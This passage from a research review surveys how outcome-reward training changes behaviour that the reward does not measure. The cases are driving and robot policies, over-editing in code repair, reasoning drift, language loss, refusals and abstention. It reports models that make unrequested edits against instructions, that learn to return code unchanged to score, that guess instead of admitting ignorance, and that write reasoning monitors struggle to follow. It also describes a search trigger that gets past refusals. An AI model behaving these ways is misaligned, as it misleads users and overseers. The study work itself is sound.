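Here, $\lambda$ is the weight on imitation, not the strength of a safety penalty. Lu and colleagues compared BC-SAC with plain imitation, with reinforcement learning alone, and with MGAIL, an imitation method that practices driving in a simulator. The table gives the percentage of segments in which the car collided or left the road, for policies trained on the hardest 10% of segments. The last column compares the distance each policy covered with the human driver's.

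| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments | Route covered, all segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1% |
| Imitation with practice (MGAIL) | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1% |
| Combined (BC-SAC) | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than plain imitation. MGAIL, which had no collision penalty, achieved about half of the combined method's improvement over plain imitation, so much of that improvement may come from practice. Across all segments, MGAIL failed least often and covered more of the route than the combined method.

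These results are good evidence that a collision penalty can help in situations that demonstrations rarely cover, but poor evidence about the side effects of an outcome reward, because the reward consisted entirely of safety penalties. The car trained with reinforcement learning alone covered only 71% of the route, perhaps because nothing in the reward encouraged it to move. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress got the car considerably farther without making it much less safe, while large rewards hurt its performance.

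The kinds of failure also changed. Lu and colleagues classified 40 failures from each of the two best methods:

| Failure | MGAIL | BC-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Small side collision | 16 | 8 |
| Driving into another vehicle | 8 | 7 |
| Leaving the road | 8 | 2 |
| Running a red light and colliding | 2 | 1 |
| Entering another lane badly and colliding | 0 | 7 |
| Being hit after departing from the recorded drive | 6 | 15 |

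The reward penalized side collisions and leaving the road, and both made up a smaller share of BC-SAC's failures. It penalized breaking lane rules only when that led to a collision, and bad lane changes made up a larger share. This could be a side effect of reward training, but the sample is small and includes only lane errors that ended in a crash. The collisions in the last row are harder to interpret because the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not brake, so some might not happen with real drivers.

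### Collisions and human-like driving in later work

Later driving research increasingly uses separate training signals for style and comfort. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, lists safety and comfort among the aims of training after imitation. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes a concurrent system, TrajHF, that used reinforcement learning to match human driving styles without explicitly considering safety. *DriveDPO* instead trains its policy to favor safer trajectories. Making a policy drive more like a human may not reduce collisions, and reducing collisions does not necessarily make the ride more comfortable.

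*VL-DPO* (2026) trains a policy to drive more like a human by having it learn from a vision-language model's choices between trajectories. Compared with imitation fine-tuning, this raised a rating-based score by 4.1% and reduced the average distance from the human path by 6.5%. In one example, the imitation models drove too cautiously, while the preference-trained model drove more efficiently and more like a person. The gain came from explicit judgments about how to drive, which a reward for reaching the destination would not include.

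Practice in a simulator does not always reduce collisions. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) included an imitation model called SMART among its baselines. Further supervised training on SMART's own simulated driving generally helped it complete more of the route, but consistently made it collide and leave the road more often. Safety therefore depends on what the training encourages the car to do in the situations it reaches, as well as on how much the car practices on its own driving.

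*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a driving policy trained by imitation may drift during reinforcement learning until it performs worse than when it started. It proposes training an imitation policy and a reinforcement learning policy in parallel instead of training one network on both objectives. But it also notes that imitation can copy human drivers' bad habits. The warning about drift contrasts with the robot experiment in *RL's Razor*, though that experiment measured forgetting on unrelated tasks, not performance on the task being trained.

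### Jerky and forceful motion

A reward for moving forward can make a walking robot stamp, shake or use far more force than it needs. Suppose one of its motors can apply a torque $u$ between −1 and 1, and the expected reward changes roughly linearly over that range, rising by $g$ for each extra unit of torque. The best action is then full force in one direction or the other. Even $g=0.1$ makes $u=1$ the best choice. If a small change in the robot's balance makes $g=-0.1$ at the next step, the best torque jumps to −1.

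A reward can still discourage rough motion indirectly, because a robot that stamps too hard may fall before it reaches its destination. But if the robot stays upright, a reward for speed is no higher for quiet steps, low energy use or less wear on the motors. Rough motion can also make otherwise harmless contact cause damage, since a fast-swinging leg hits a table harder than a slow one.

A designer can discourage forceful motion by subtracting an effort penalty $cu^2$. The best torque is then $g/(2c)$, as long as it is within the motor's range. With $g=0.1$ and $c=0.5$, this is 0.1, a tenth of the force that the robot would otherwise use. A smoothness penalty works on changes instead. If $u_{\text{old}}$ is the previous torque and the penalty is $c(u-u_{\text{old}})^2$, then the best torque is

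$$u=u_{\text{old}}+\frac{g}{2c}.$$

With the same numbers, the motor changes its torque by only 0.1 at each step. A robot can avoid a smoothness penalty while pushing steadily at full force, and a large effort penalty may make it use too little force to walk.

A motion prior, which pulls the robot toward demonstrated movements, avoids having to list every feature of a good gait. Suppose that demonstrators' torques in some position have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the designer adds a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from them. If the robot's torques keep the same spread, their best mean is

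$$u=\mu+\frac{g\sigma^2}{\lambda}.$$

When torque does not affect reward, $g$ is zero and the robot moves as the demonstrators did. With $\mu=0.3$, $\sigma=0.2$, $\lambda=0.1$ and $g=0.1$, the robot uses an average torque of 0.34 instead of 1. The prior allows larger departures where the demonstrators varied more, which makes sense if they varied because the exact movement did not matter.

Waymo's experiment shows the same contrast in cars. With reinforcement learning alone, the policy chose extreme steering and acceleration much more often than people did, causing swerves and abrupt changes of speed. Adding the imitation term made the distribution of its actions similar to that of human drivers. Failures on the hardest segments also fell from 4.33% to 2.59%, so driving more like people did not make the policy worse at avoiding collisions. Both versions had the same reward, so the improvement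 in style came from the demonstrations.

A motion prior can be no gentler than the movements it copies, and imitation itself may introduce errors. In Fan and colleagues' tabletop tests, where most of the policies had learned by imitation, robots often exceeded the force limits. When they did, the longest spike typically lasted a single control step. Displaced objects usually stayed displaced for much longer, so a brief mistake could have a lasting effect.

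## Code repair experiments that measure unneeded edits

When experimenters plant a bug in working code, they know the smallest fix and can count every change beyond it. Researchers call these extra changes over-editing. For many robot tasks, by contrast, nobody knows how little damage a successful attempt could do. Three groups have trained the same model with and without a reward for small edits, so their experiments show fairly directly how an outcome reward affects behavior it doesn't measure.

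### Measuring unneeded edits

Zhu and colleagues took 400 short, working Python functions and made one or two small changes to each, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" or shifting a list index by one. They kept only the functions that then failed their tests. Half of the fixes require changing a single token (a name, operator, keyword or punctuation mark), and none affects more than two lines.

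Let $C$ be the broken function, $G$ the original and $M$ the model's repair. The distance $d(X,Y)$ is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn $X$ into $Y$, divided by the length of the longer one. The excess edit is

$$E(M)=d(M,C)-d(G,C).$$

If a 100-token function has one wrong token and the model replaces 21 tokens, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20. A repair that changes only the wrong token has an excess of 0.

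GPT-5.4's sixty-line repair of a one-line bug included extra code that validated inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve, none of which the tests required. Other models attempted the same bug five times each, and among those that passed every time, the lowest median was two inserted lines. Across all 400 functions, with extended reasoning off, the average excess was 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.30 for GPT-5.5 and 0.33 for GPT-5.4.

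The measure agrees well with human judgment. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs. Where a majority preferred one repair, that repair also scored better on the measure 95% of the time for ease of review and 97% for faithfulness to the original. In a separate check of 100 repairs that scored high for excess edits, 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary changes, and the rest were valid alternative fixes.

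Most extra code mainly takes up reviewers' time, but some of it changes what the program does. Of 530 passing repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, GPT-5.5 classed 35% as changing the function's outputs or other effects, though labels from different models agreed only moderately on this category. In one case, a program had written its measurements as one record per line, and the repaired version wrote a single list instead. The tests didn't catch the change, but any other program that read the file line by line would probably have failed.

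### Four ways to teach small edits

Zhu and colleagues then trained a model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 4,100 broken programs. They compared four methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning used the smallest repair as the demonstration.
- Rejection-sampled fine-tuning used the model's own repairs. The model wrote eight for each program and trained on the three smallest that passed.
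- DPO trained the model to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
- Reinforcement learning used 16 attempts per program, with a reward for passing the tests and making small edits.

The table shows results on the kinds of bugs used in training and on 20 other kinds. The figures for excess edits include only repairs that passed. The last column gives the percentage-point change on LiveCodeBench, a general programming test.

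| Training | Correct, familiar bugs | Correct, unfamiliar bugs | Excess, unfamiliar bugs | General coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | −14.9 |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | −6.9 |
| DPO | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | −4.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | +0.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning copied perfectly careful demonstrations, and its successful repairs contained almost no unneeded edits, but it failed on more than half of the unfamiliar bugs. The other three methods succeeded about equally often, so their excess edits are easier to compare. Reinforcement learning had about half as much excess as the other two. It also kept the model's general coding skill, as *RL's Razor* would predict. Cutting the number of attempts from 16 to 8 did not remove its advantage, so having more samples doesn't explain it.

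The trained preference carried over to real bugs in another language, Java. The 4-billion-parameter model repaired about 7% of them both before and after training, but its average excess fell from 0.114 to 0.060. A 14-billion-parameter model repaired about 15%, and its excess fell from 0.105 to 0.074. Training a small set of added weights worked nearly as well as training the whole model, which suggests the model was learning a preference more than a new skill.

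However, all four methods had information about edit size. For reinforcement learning, a failed repair earned −0.2 and a passing one earned

$$r(M)=0.1-E(M).$$

A passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored worse than a failure. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning is a good way to teach small edits when the reward favors them, but not that rewarding only correctness leads to small edits.

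### When the reward counts only correctness

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for correctness alone. The model's excess on unfamiliar bugs was then 0.189, almost four times as high as with the full reward, and its success rate was slightly lower, at 73.5%. Rejection-sampled fine-tuning, a form of imitation, did better on both measures, though it used demonstrations chosen for their small size.

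The paper's tables don't include the untrained model on this test. The group's earlier blog post reports an excess of 0.169 for that model, which would mean that training on correctness slightly increased over-editing. But the paper doesn't establish that both figures come from the same test set, so a difference of 0.02 is too small to rely on.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, compared two sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder before and after reinforcement learning to repair Python and Verilog code. Verilog is a language for describing electronic circuits. They trained one version of each model with GRPO on correctness alone, and another with an added penalty for large edits. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of attempts that passed. The second, calculated from the published averages, is the share of passing attempts that edited no more lines than the reference fix.

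| Model and language | Before training | Correctness only | Correctness and edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Python | 54%, 63% | 81%, 43% | 79%, 86% |
| 7B, Python | 86%, 70% | 90%, 53% | 91%, 90% |
| 3B, Verilog | 46%, 74% | 48%, 39% | 53%, 71% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57%, 64% | 68%, 12% | 69%, 99% |

Training on correctness alone led to more unneeded edits in successful repairs in all four cases. The trained models may have been solving harder problems, which tend to invite larger rewrites, but this can explain little of the increase for the smaller model in Verilog, because its success rate rose by only two percentage points while the share of small repairs fell from 74% to 39%.

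The tendency to make unneeded edits also transferred between programming languages. After a model was trained on correctness in Python, the share of its Verilog attempts that were both correct and small fell from 36% to 11%, and its overall success rate in Verilog fell from 57% to 49%.

### A comparison with imitation

Unlike the study by Ke and colleagues, *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) includes a model trained by imitation. It compares an untrained model, supervised fine-tuning, and GRPO with and without an edit-aware reward, all on the same 1,205 programs. It measures edit precision, the share of edited lines that were needed to repair the bug. To find those lines, the researchers put each part of a model's edit into an otherwise correct program and searched for the smallest piece with which the program still passed the tests.

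| Model | Training | Tests passed | Edit precision | Lines edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | None | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 |
| 4B | Supervised fine-tuning | 41.2% | 39.7% | 10.2 |
| 4B | GRPO, tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 |
| 4B | GRPO, edit-aware | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 |
| 9B | None | 41.2% | 43.9% | 13.7 |
| 9B | Supervised fine-tuning | 47.9% | 50.6% | 7.2 |
| 9B | GRPO, tests only | 63.9% | 41.7% | 11.9 |
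| 9B | GRPO, edit-aware | 62.5% | 67.7% | 3.0 |
| 27B | None | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 |
| 27B | GRPO, tests only | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 |
| 27B | GRPO, edit-aware | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 |

With a reward for passing tests, precision fell at all three model sizes. The rise in success should by itself have raised average precision, because an edit that repairs nothing has zero precision. The average number of edited lines changed less consistently, falling in the two smaller models and rising only in the largest. That average covers all attempts, including failures, so a few complete rewrites can change it greatly.

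Supervised fine-tuning gave higher precision and smaller edits than tests-only GRPO at both model sizes where Zhan and colleagues tried it. But the fine-tuned models also passed far fewer tests, so the two methods were not compared at equal success rates. The fine-tuning data was also selected for good edits. The untrained model wrote 16 repairs for each program, and fine-tuning used the two passing repairs with the best edit scores. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen passing repairs would be a fairer comparison with a reward for passing, but the study did not include it.

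Together with the results of Zhu and colleagues, this suggests that the information in the training signal matters more than the training method. Reinforcement learning produced smaller edits than training the model to imitate its own selected repairs when both methods had information about edit size, but larger edits without that information.

Every prompt in the PreciseCoder experiments also told the model to fix only the bugs and make minimal edits. Training on test results therefore made the models worse at following an explicit instruction, which is more troubling than if the prompts had not mentioned edits. Rajani and colleagues found a similar decline in performance on a general test of instruction following after GRPO.

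### Whether the Price equation predicted the change

Zhan and colleagues also sampled 16 repairs per task from the untrained 4B and 9B models. Passing repairs tended to be slightly smaller than failing ones, with an average correlation of 0.13 to 0.14 between passing and editing fewer lines. By the Price equation, rewarding correctness should have made edits slightly smaller at first.

On the held-out programs, these two models' average edit shrank. But in the 4B model's training attempts, edits grew over the first 50 updates as success rose. Later, after success had begun to level off, they grew from 3.94 to 8.28 lines.

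This may be because an average correlation gives every task the same weight. The covariance formula for GRPO instead multiplies each task's correlation by the standard deviation of its edit sizes, so a few tasks where edit sizes vary a lot could outweigh many where they hardly vary. The relationship between edit size and success may also have changed as the model learned. Zhan and colleagues tested neither explanation, but the result suggests that a weak correlation before training is a poor basis for a forecast.

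### Code that was already correct

A model can also edit code that has no bug. Zhan and colleagues gave their models 1,512 correct programs with the usual prompt, which stated that the code contained errors.

| Model | Left unchanged, before and after GRPO | Broken, before and after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 30.6%, 19.3% | 19.3%, 17.8% |
| 9B | 36.6%, 30.7% | 18.7%, 11.4% |
| 27B | 31.1%, 26.9% | 15.5%, 12.6% |

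After GRPO training on test results, the models edited correct code more often but broke it less often, because each edit was less likely to do damage. Dividing the second column by the share of programs edited gives the share of edits that broke the program, which fell from about 28% to 22% for the 4B model and from about 29% to 16% for the 9B model.

The prompt was misleading, so Zhan and colleagues tried another that told the model to check for bugs first and return the code unchanged if there were none. Every model improved. The untrained models now returned 68% to 76% of the programs unchanged, compared with 51% to 68% for the models trained on test results. The trained models had broken fewer programs under the earlier prompt, but this advantage nearly disappeared, and at 9B and 27B they broke slightly more than the untrained ones.

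The likely cause is that every training program contained a bug, so the model always had to edit something. When Zhan and colleagues added correct programs to the training set and rewarded the model for leaving them unchanged, the 4B model left 74% of the test programs unchanged under the original prompt. Its success on real bugs fell from 55.1% to 50.6%, although its repairs became much more precise.

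The edit-aware reward raised the share of correct programs left unchanged to between 46% and 52%, even though training included no correct programs. This figure overstates how well the models recognize correct code. The 9B model used its entire reasoning allowance on 99% of these programs, and it left only 14% of the others unchanged. When it left a program unchanged, it was often because it had reached the reasoning limit before settling on a bug.

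The evidence from full software projects is also mixed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source projects, the untrained 27B model's successful patches changed 62% more lines than the developers' own. Training on test results reduced this excess to 47%, and training with the edit-aware reward reduced it to 42%. But when the issue had been fixed before the agent started, the untrained model broke 11.0% of the projects, the one trained on test results broke 13.1%, and the one trained with the edit-aware reward broke 8.9%.

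### How a small edit penalty works

Ke and colleagues' penalty for large edits is small. A failed repair earns 0, and a passing repair earns between 0.95 and 1, depending on the size of its edit relative to those of the other passing attempts. The penalty applies only when at least 80% of the attempts at a task pass, so it doesn't discourage large edits while the model is still learning to fix the bug.

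A reward difference of a few hundredths is enough to train on because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all eight attempts at a repair pass, four by editing 2 lines and four by editing 10. The small repairs earn about 0.987 and the large ones 0.963. After normalization, their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if half had passed and half had failed. If the reward measured only correctness, this group would produce no training signal.

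PreciseCoder's reward gives two-thirds of its weight to the tests and one-third to a score that combines edit precision with the share of bugs fixed. Zhan and colleagues also tested Ke and colleagues' penalty. PreciseCoder produced smaller edits than that penalty did, and the 4B and 9B models kept more of their success rate with it. However, PreciseCoder needs a reference repair for every training program, while the simpler penalty needs only the broken program and the model's answer.

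A badly balanced edit penalty can teach a model to do too little. Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, trained Olmo3 7B to update functions written in the programming language Rust. Their reward multiplies a score for correctness by a score for small changes:

$$R=\frac{0.2\,b+0.4\,p_{\text{old}}+0.4\,p_{\text{new}}}{1+0.33\,D_m/D_h}.$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the code compiles, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the share of previously failing tests that now pass. $D_m$ and $D_h$ are the sizes of the model's edit and the human developer's edit, each calculated as $(1 + \text{changed characters}) \times (1 + \text{changed lines})$.

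A perfect edit of the same size as the developer's scores 0.75, while one that changes 1.5 times as many characters and lines scores only about 0.57. Returning the function unchanged scores almost 0.6, as long as it still compiles with the rest of the update, because it passes all the old tests. The model could therefore score higher by changing nothing than by making the larger edit. The trained model returned about 20% of the functions unchanged, and it often failed to carry a renamed item through the code when asked.

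Training roughly halved the size of edits. On functions written by Qwen3.5, for example, the average fell from 413 to 233 characters. But on tasks that the model solved both before and after training, the average fell only from 93 to 74 characters for Qwen3.5's functions and rose from 94 to 96 for Olmo3.1's. Much of the overall reduction therefore came from tasks that the model failed before training, after it, or both. The share of tasks solved rose for four of the five sources of code but stayed at 25% or below.

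Zhong and colleagues did not train a version on correctness alone, so their experiment doesn't show whether outcome reward causes over-editing. Before any of this training, four open-weight models made smaller changes to their own code than to other models' code in 14 of 16 pairings, though only 7 of the differences were statistically significant. This suggests that some over-editing may instead come from models converting unfamiliar code to their own style.

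### Instructions, reasoning and finished models

Over-editing in these models is partly a default that developers can override by asking for smaller edits. When Zhu and colleagues prompted models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the average excess across 50 model settings fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and success rose from 81.5% to 83.7%. For Qwen3-14B, a limit of three edited lines reduced the excess from 0.123 to 0.024 with almost no change in success.

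Instructing a model to make small edits is less dependable than training it to. In Ke and colleagues' Verilog test, a request for minimal changes raised GPT-4's share of correct, small fixes from 2% to 22%, but the model's overall success rate fell from 70% to 56%. Zhong and colleagues found that a strict prompt did not consistently reduce Olmo3 7B's edits.

Zhu and colleagues compared models with extended reasoning on and off. Under the plain prompt, reasoning slightly reduced excess edits for most of the models. With the added clause, it helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made DeepSeek V3.2's edits larger. Because these comparisons only switch reasoning on or off at the time of use, they don't isolate the effect of the reinforcement learning that taught the models to reason.

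DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come closer to such a comparison because they share a base model, and R1 had much more reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. Under the plain prompt, R1 solved 82% of the problems with an average excess of 0.232, and V3 solved 80% with 0.201. With the added clause, both had an excess of 0.171. R1's repairs added less complexity to the control flow than V3's under both prompts. But R1's training also included rounds of imitation, and the two models' training data differ, so R1's larger excess under the plain prompt can't be attributed to outcome reward.

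## Training experiments on language, refusals and other unrewarded behavior

A reward for passing tests does not measure edit size, and it also gives no credit for reasoning that people can follow, answering in the user's language, refusing harmful requests or admitting ignorance. Several groups have tracked these behaviors during training, sometimes comparing the model with a copy trained by imitation. Most of the changes they found do no direct damage, so the experiments mainly show when training alters unscored behavior and in which direction.

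### Whether people can follow the reasoning

DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, an early case of drift from ordinary language under outcome reward. Sullivan and Koller have since compared such drift under each kind of training.

Their proof that imitation limits this drift and outcome reward doesn't rests on what each objective scores. If $x$ is a question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the correct answer, the expected reward is

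$$\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

The sum covers every possible reasoning text, so only the answer affects the reward. Suppose a model can reach the right answer equally well in plain English or in a private shorthand, and uses English 90% of the time. If it switches to using shorthand 99% of the time, its reward stays the same, but its loss under supervised fine-tuning on English reasoning would rise from about 0.1 to 4.6. Training that keeps lowering this loss cannot make the demonstrated text arbitrarily unlikely, but it can still allow a lot of drift if the demonstrations don't resemble ordinary writing.

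Sullivan and Koller also prove that capping drift caps reward, but this is weaker evidence about readability than it seems. They measure drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, including the answer as well as the reasoning. People sometimes give wrong answers, so the divergence is infinite for a model that never does, even if it reasons in perfect English. They acknowledge that the change can occur entirely in the answers, but still count it as drift.

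They trained three small base models on school mathematics, with five runs per method. They cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three other models (the readers) predict the trained model's eventual answer from the partial reasoning alone, without the question. The last two columns summarize the difference in the readers' scores across the ten points. A negative number means the reward-trained model's reasoning was harder to follow than the imitation-trained model's.

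| Model | Accuracy before training | After imitation | After outcome reward | Readability gap, best versions | Readability gap, equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 2% | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 1% | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 20% | 63% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Qwen could already do much of the task. On another 41% of problems, it gave the right answer first but lost credit because it then made up new questions until it ran out of space. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Llama and Gemma had to learn something new, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift accompanies the discovery of new behavior. This fits *RL's Razor*, since a model that can succeed by doing more of what it already does doesn't need to drift far. But the conclusion rests on one dataset and three models, and Qwen differs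 from the other two in more ways than its starting ability.

The Llama and Gemma runs also drifted in different directions. Reward-trained copies of the same model followed one another's reasoning less well than imitation-trained copies did. A developer who hopes to catch side effects by having one model read another's reasoning therefore can't assume that the reader will understand it, even if both are copies of the same model.

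### Skills in languages that the reward did not cover

A model can also lose a useful skill in one language while gaining it in another. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) studied a 30-billion-parameter model that covers English and eight Indian languages. They trained it with GRPO from a supervised checkpoint, on mathematics, structured data, workplace tools and multiple-choice questions. None of the rewards depended on the language of the answer.

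| Test | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 48.7 | 84.8 |
| Finding an answer in an English passage (XQuAD) | 67.2 | 78.9 |
| Finding an answer in an Indic passage (XQuAD) | 36.5 | 17.2 |
| Finding an answer in an Indic passage (IndicQA) | 26.4 | 17.7 |
| Indic multiple choice (IndicMMLU-Pro) | 47.1 | 68.9 |
| Translation into Indic languages (FLORES) | 14.6 | 36.3 |

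The model got worse at finding answers in Indic-language passages, but not at Indic languages in general or at finding answers in passages in general. On the Indic XQuAD questions, the share of answers written in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%, although measurements of answer language varied between the group's rounds of testing. More lenient grading hardly changed the score.

Raj and colleagues looked for the cause in the rewards. When the model's attempts at one prompt included both Latin-script and Indic-script answers, the Latin-script ones earned 0.168 more reward on average. Nearly all of this difference came from the structured-data and workplace tasks, where English field names and commands satisfy the grader. By the covariance formula, this association should make English answers more common even though English is not itself a reward criterion. However, the estimate depends on how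 the answers are filtered, and it falls to 0.066 when very short answers are included. The Latin-script answers may also have been better in other ways.

The gain in mathematics calls for similar caution, because the model may have learned more about presenting answers than about mathematics. The grader looked for a final answer in a box, and the share of responses with one rose from 55% to 92%. Among boxed answers, accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%.

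A second version, trained from the same supervised checkpoint, added Indic instruction-following tasks and a reward for answering in the requested script. Its score on the Indic XQuAD questions reached 50.4, but it scored about 13 points lower than the first version on a programming test and 14 points lower on a general knowledge test. Even with the script reward, the share of output in the requested script fell from 95.1% to 84.6% on one set of translated instructions.

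### A judge that could see the answers

Raj and colleagues trained the second version further against a judge, a separate model that read whole answers and compared them in pairs. After 20 steps, the score on Indic XQuAD had fallen from 50.4 to 17.7. The drop suggests that the earlier reward's failure to measure how the model answered was not the only problem.

XQuAD answers are a few words copied from the passage. Raj and colleagues suggest that a judge of helpfulness prefers fuller answers, though they did not measure this preference. Answers grew much longer in training with the judge, even though the reward included a bonus for the shortest acceptable one. The model's score for following Indic-language instructions based on a supplied text rose from 60.0 to 64.0, and that task calls for the kind of prose a judge would probably like. Because both tasks use Indic languages and a supplied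 text, neither feature can explain the loss on XQuAD by itself.

A judge that can see a behavior can reward or penalize it. A judge that favors long answers directly discourages short ones. None of the judge's training rewards specifically encouraged copying from a passage, so nothing offset this pressure. A judge could also fail to discourage a side effect it can see. For example, if it sees a robot's whole delivery, it might detect a broken vase and still score that delivery higher because it was faster.

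Training the damaged model to imitate its earlier version's word probabilities, with no task reward, reversed most of the loss, bringing the score back to 47.1 in 20 steps. Each result comes from a single run, and no copy received further supervised training in place of GRPO, so the experiment doesn't show whether imitation would have avoided the original decline.

### Refusing harmful requests

Refusals have held up better. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, argue that training on checkable tasks need not weaken them. Their bound on how far the safety rate can move is the covariance formula with safety as the trait. It applies to training with a KL penalty that reaches the exact optimum. If safety and success are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and the safety rate doesn't change.

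Rewarding correct mathematics answers doesn't directly encourage or discourage refusals, but the bound applies separately to each prompt, so it doesn't limit how much training on mathematics problems changes responses to harmful requests. Cho and colleagues also give a worst-case bound for when independence fails, but it is loose. If training raises a policy's success rate from 90% to 100%, this bound allows safety to change by up to 33 percentage points. If the success rate starts at 50%, it allows any change.

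In their experiments, the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points on average after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. The average hides a pattern. These are the rates on the largest of their five test sets, with 1,000 harmful prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
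| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reward, mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reward, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Imitation (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

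The improvement came from a mathematics model that rarely refused harmful requests before training. The models that already refused most of them got slightly worse. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the change is too large to be sampling error, though its rates on the four smaller test sets barely changed. The last three rows are the fairest comparison because they share a starting model, and they show reinforcement learning doing much less harm than imitation. But other teams trained the two imitation models on their own data, so the gap may not be due to the method alone.

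### When a search tool gets around the refusal

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) found a weakness that ordinary tests miss. They trained Qwen and Llama models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions with a search engine, mainly rewarding a correct final answer. Given harmful requests in the usual way, the trained models refused about as often as the original models, with refusal scores around 92 for Qwen and 97 for Llama. A typical trained Qwen model, when asked about laundering money, searched for its legal consequences. The Llama model issued harmful queries in 57.1% of cases with web search, despite its high refusal score.

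Yang and colleagues then used a short trigger that made the model search before it could refuse. This also made the starting models less safe, but the trained models went on to make several harmful searches in a row. The trained models' search-safety scores were up to 68.6% lower than the starting model's for Qwen and 69.6% lower for Llama.

Much of this comes from the task, where a query that closely follows the question tends to find the answer. Training therefore rewards literal queries, which are harmful when the question is harmful. Over 200 training steps, the models got better at answering questions, but their searches under the trigger became less safe. Safety fell more with GRPO than with PPO, perhaps because GRPO gives every part of a successful attempt the same credit.

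Training on harmless questions could also prevent the damage. The researchers found a direction in the starting model's internal activity that separated harmful queries from harmless ones, and penalized queries that moved along it. This restored search safety to its original level with little loss of accuracy, while the same penalty on a random direction had no effect. As with edit size, reinforcement learning preserved the behavior once the reward included it.

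### Saying "I don't know"

Models more easily lose their willingness to admit ignorance. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on competition mathematics with PPO and tested them on problems with missing or contradictory information. Every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so on 30% of one set of unanswerable problems before training and 8% after. The rate also fell for the other three models, most of which started low.

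Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, give a simple rule that accounts for this. Suppose a correct answer earns $r$, "I don't know" earns $b$, and the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers. Answering earns $pr$ on average, so GRPO favors it when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

An ordinary correctness reward gives nothing for admitting ignorance ($b=0$), so even a guess with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right has a higher expected reward. With $r=1$ for a correct answer and $b=0.3$ for abstaining, the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above 30%. In practice, a network that generalizes between questions may answer nearly everything or nearly nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, one of which rewarded a small model for abstaining on school mathematics. Whenever the ratio was above 1, the model kept trying to answer.

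Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned reward. The table compares models trained with and without these problems.

| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable problems, without and with | Accuracy on simple mathematics, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 90%, 85% |
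| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 83%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 80%, 80% |

Abstention carried over to factual questions that nobody can answer, where Qwen2.5-7B's rate rose from 1% to 94%. The smallest model learned to abstain only when a larger share of its training problems, about 30%, were unanswerable. The test counts only the exact phrase in the answer box, so a model that explained what was missing and then put something else in the box would count as having guessed.

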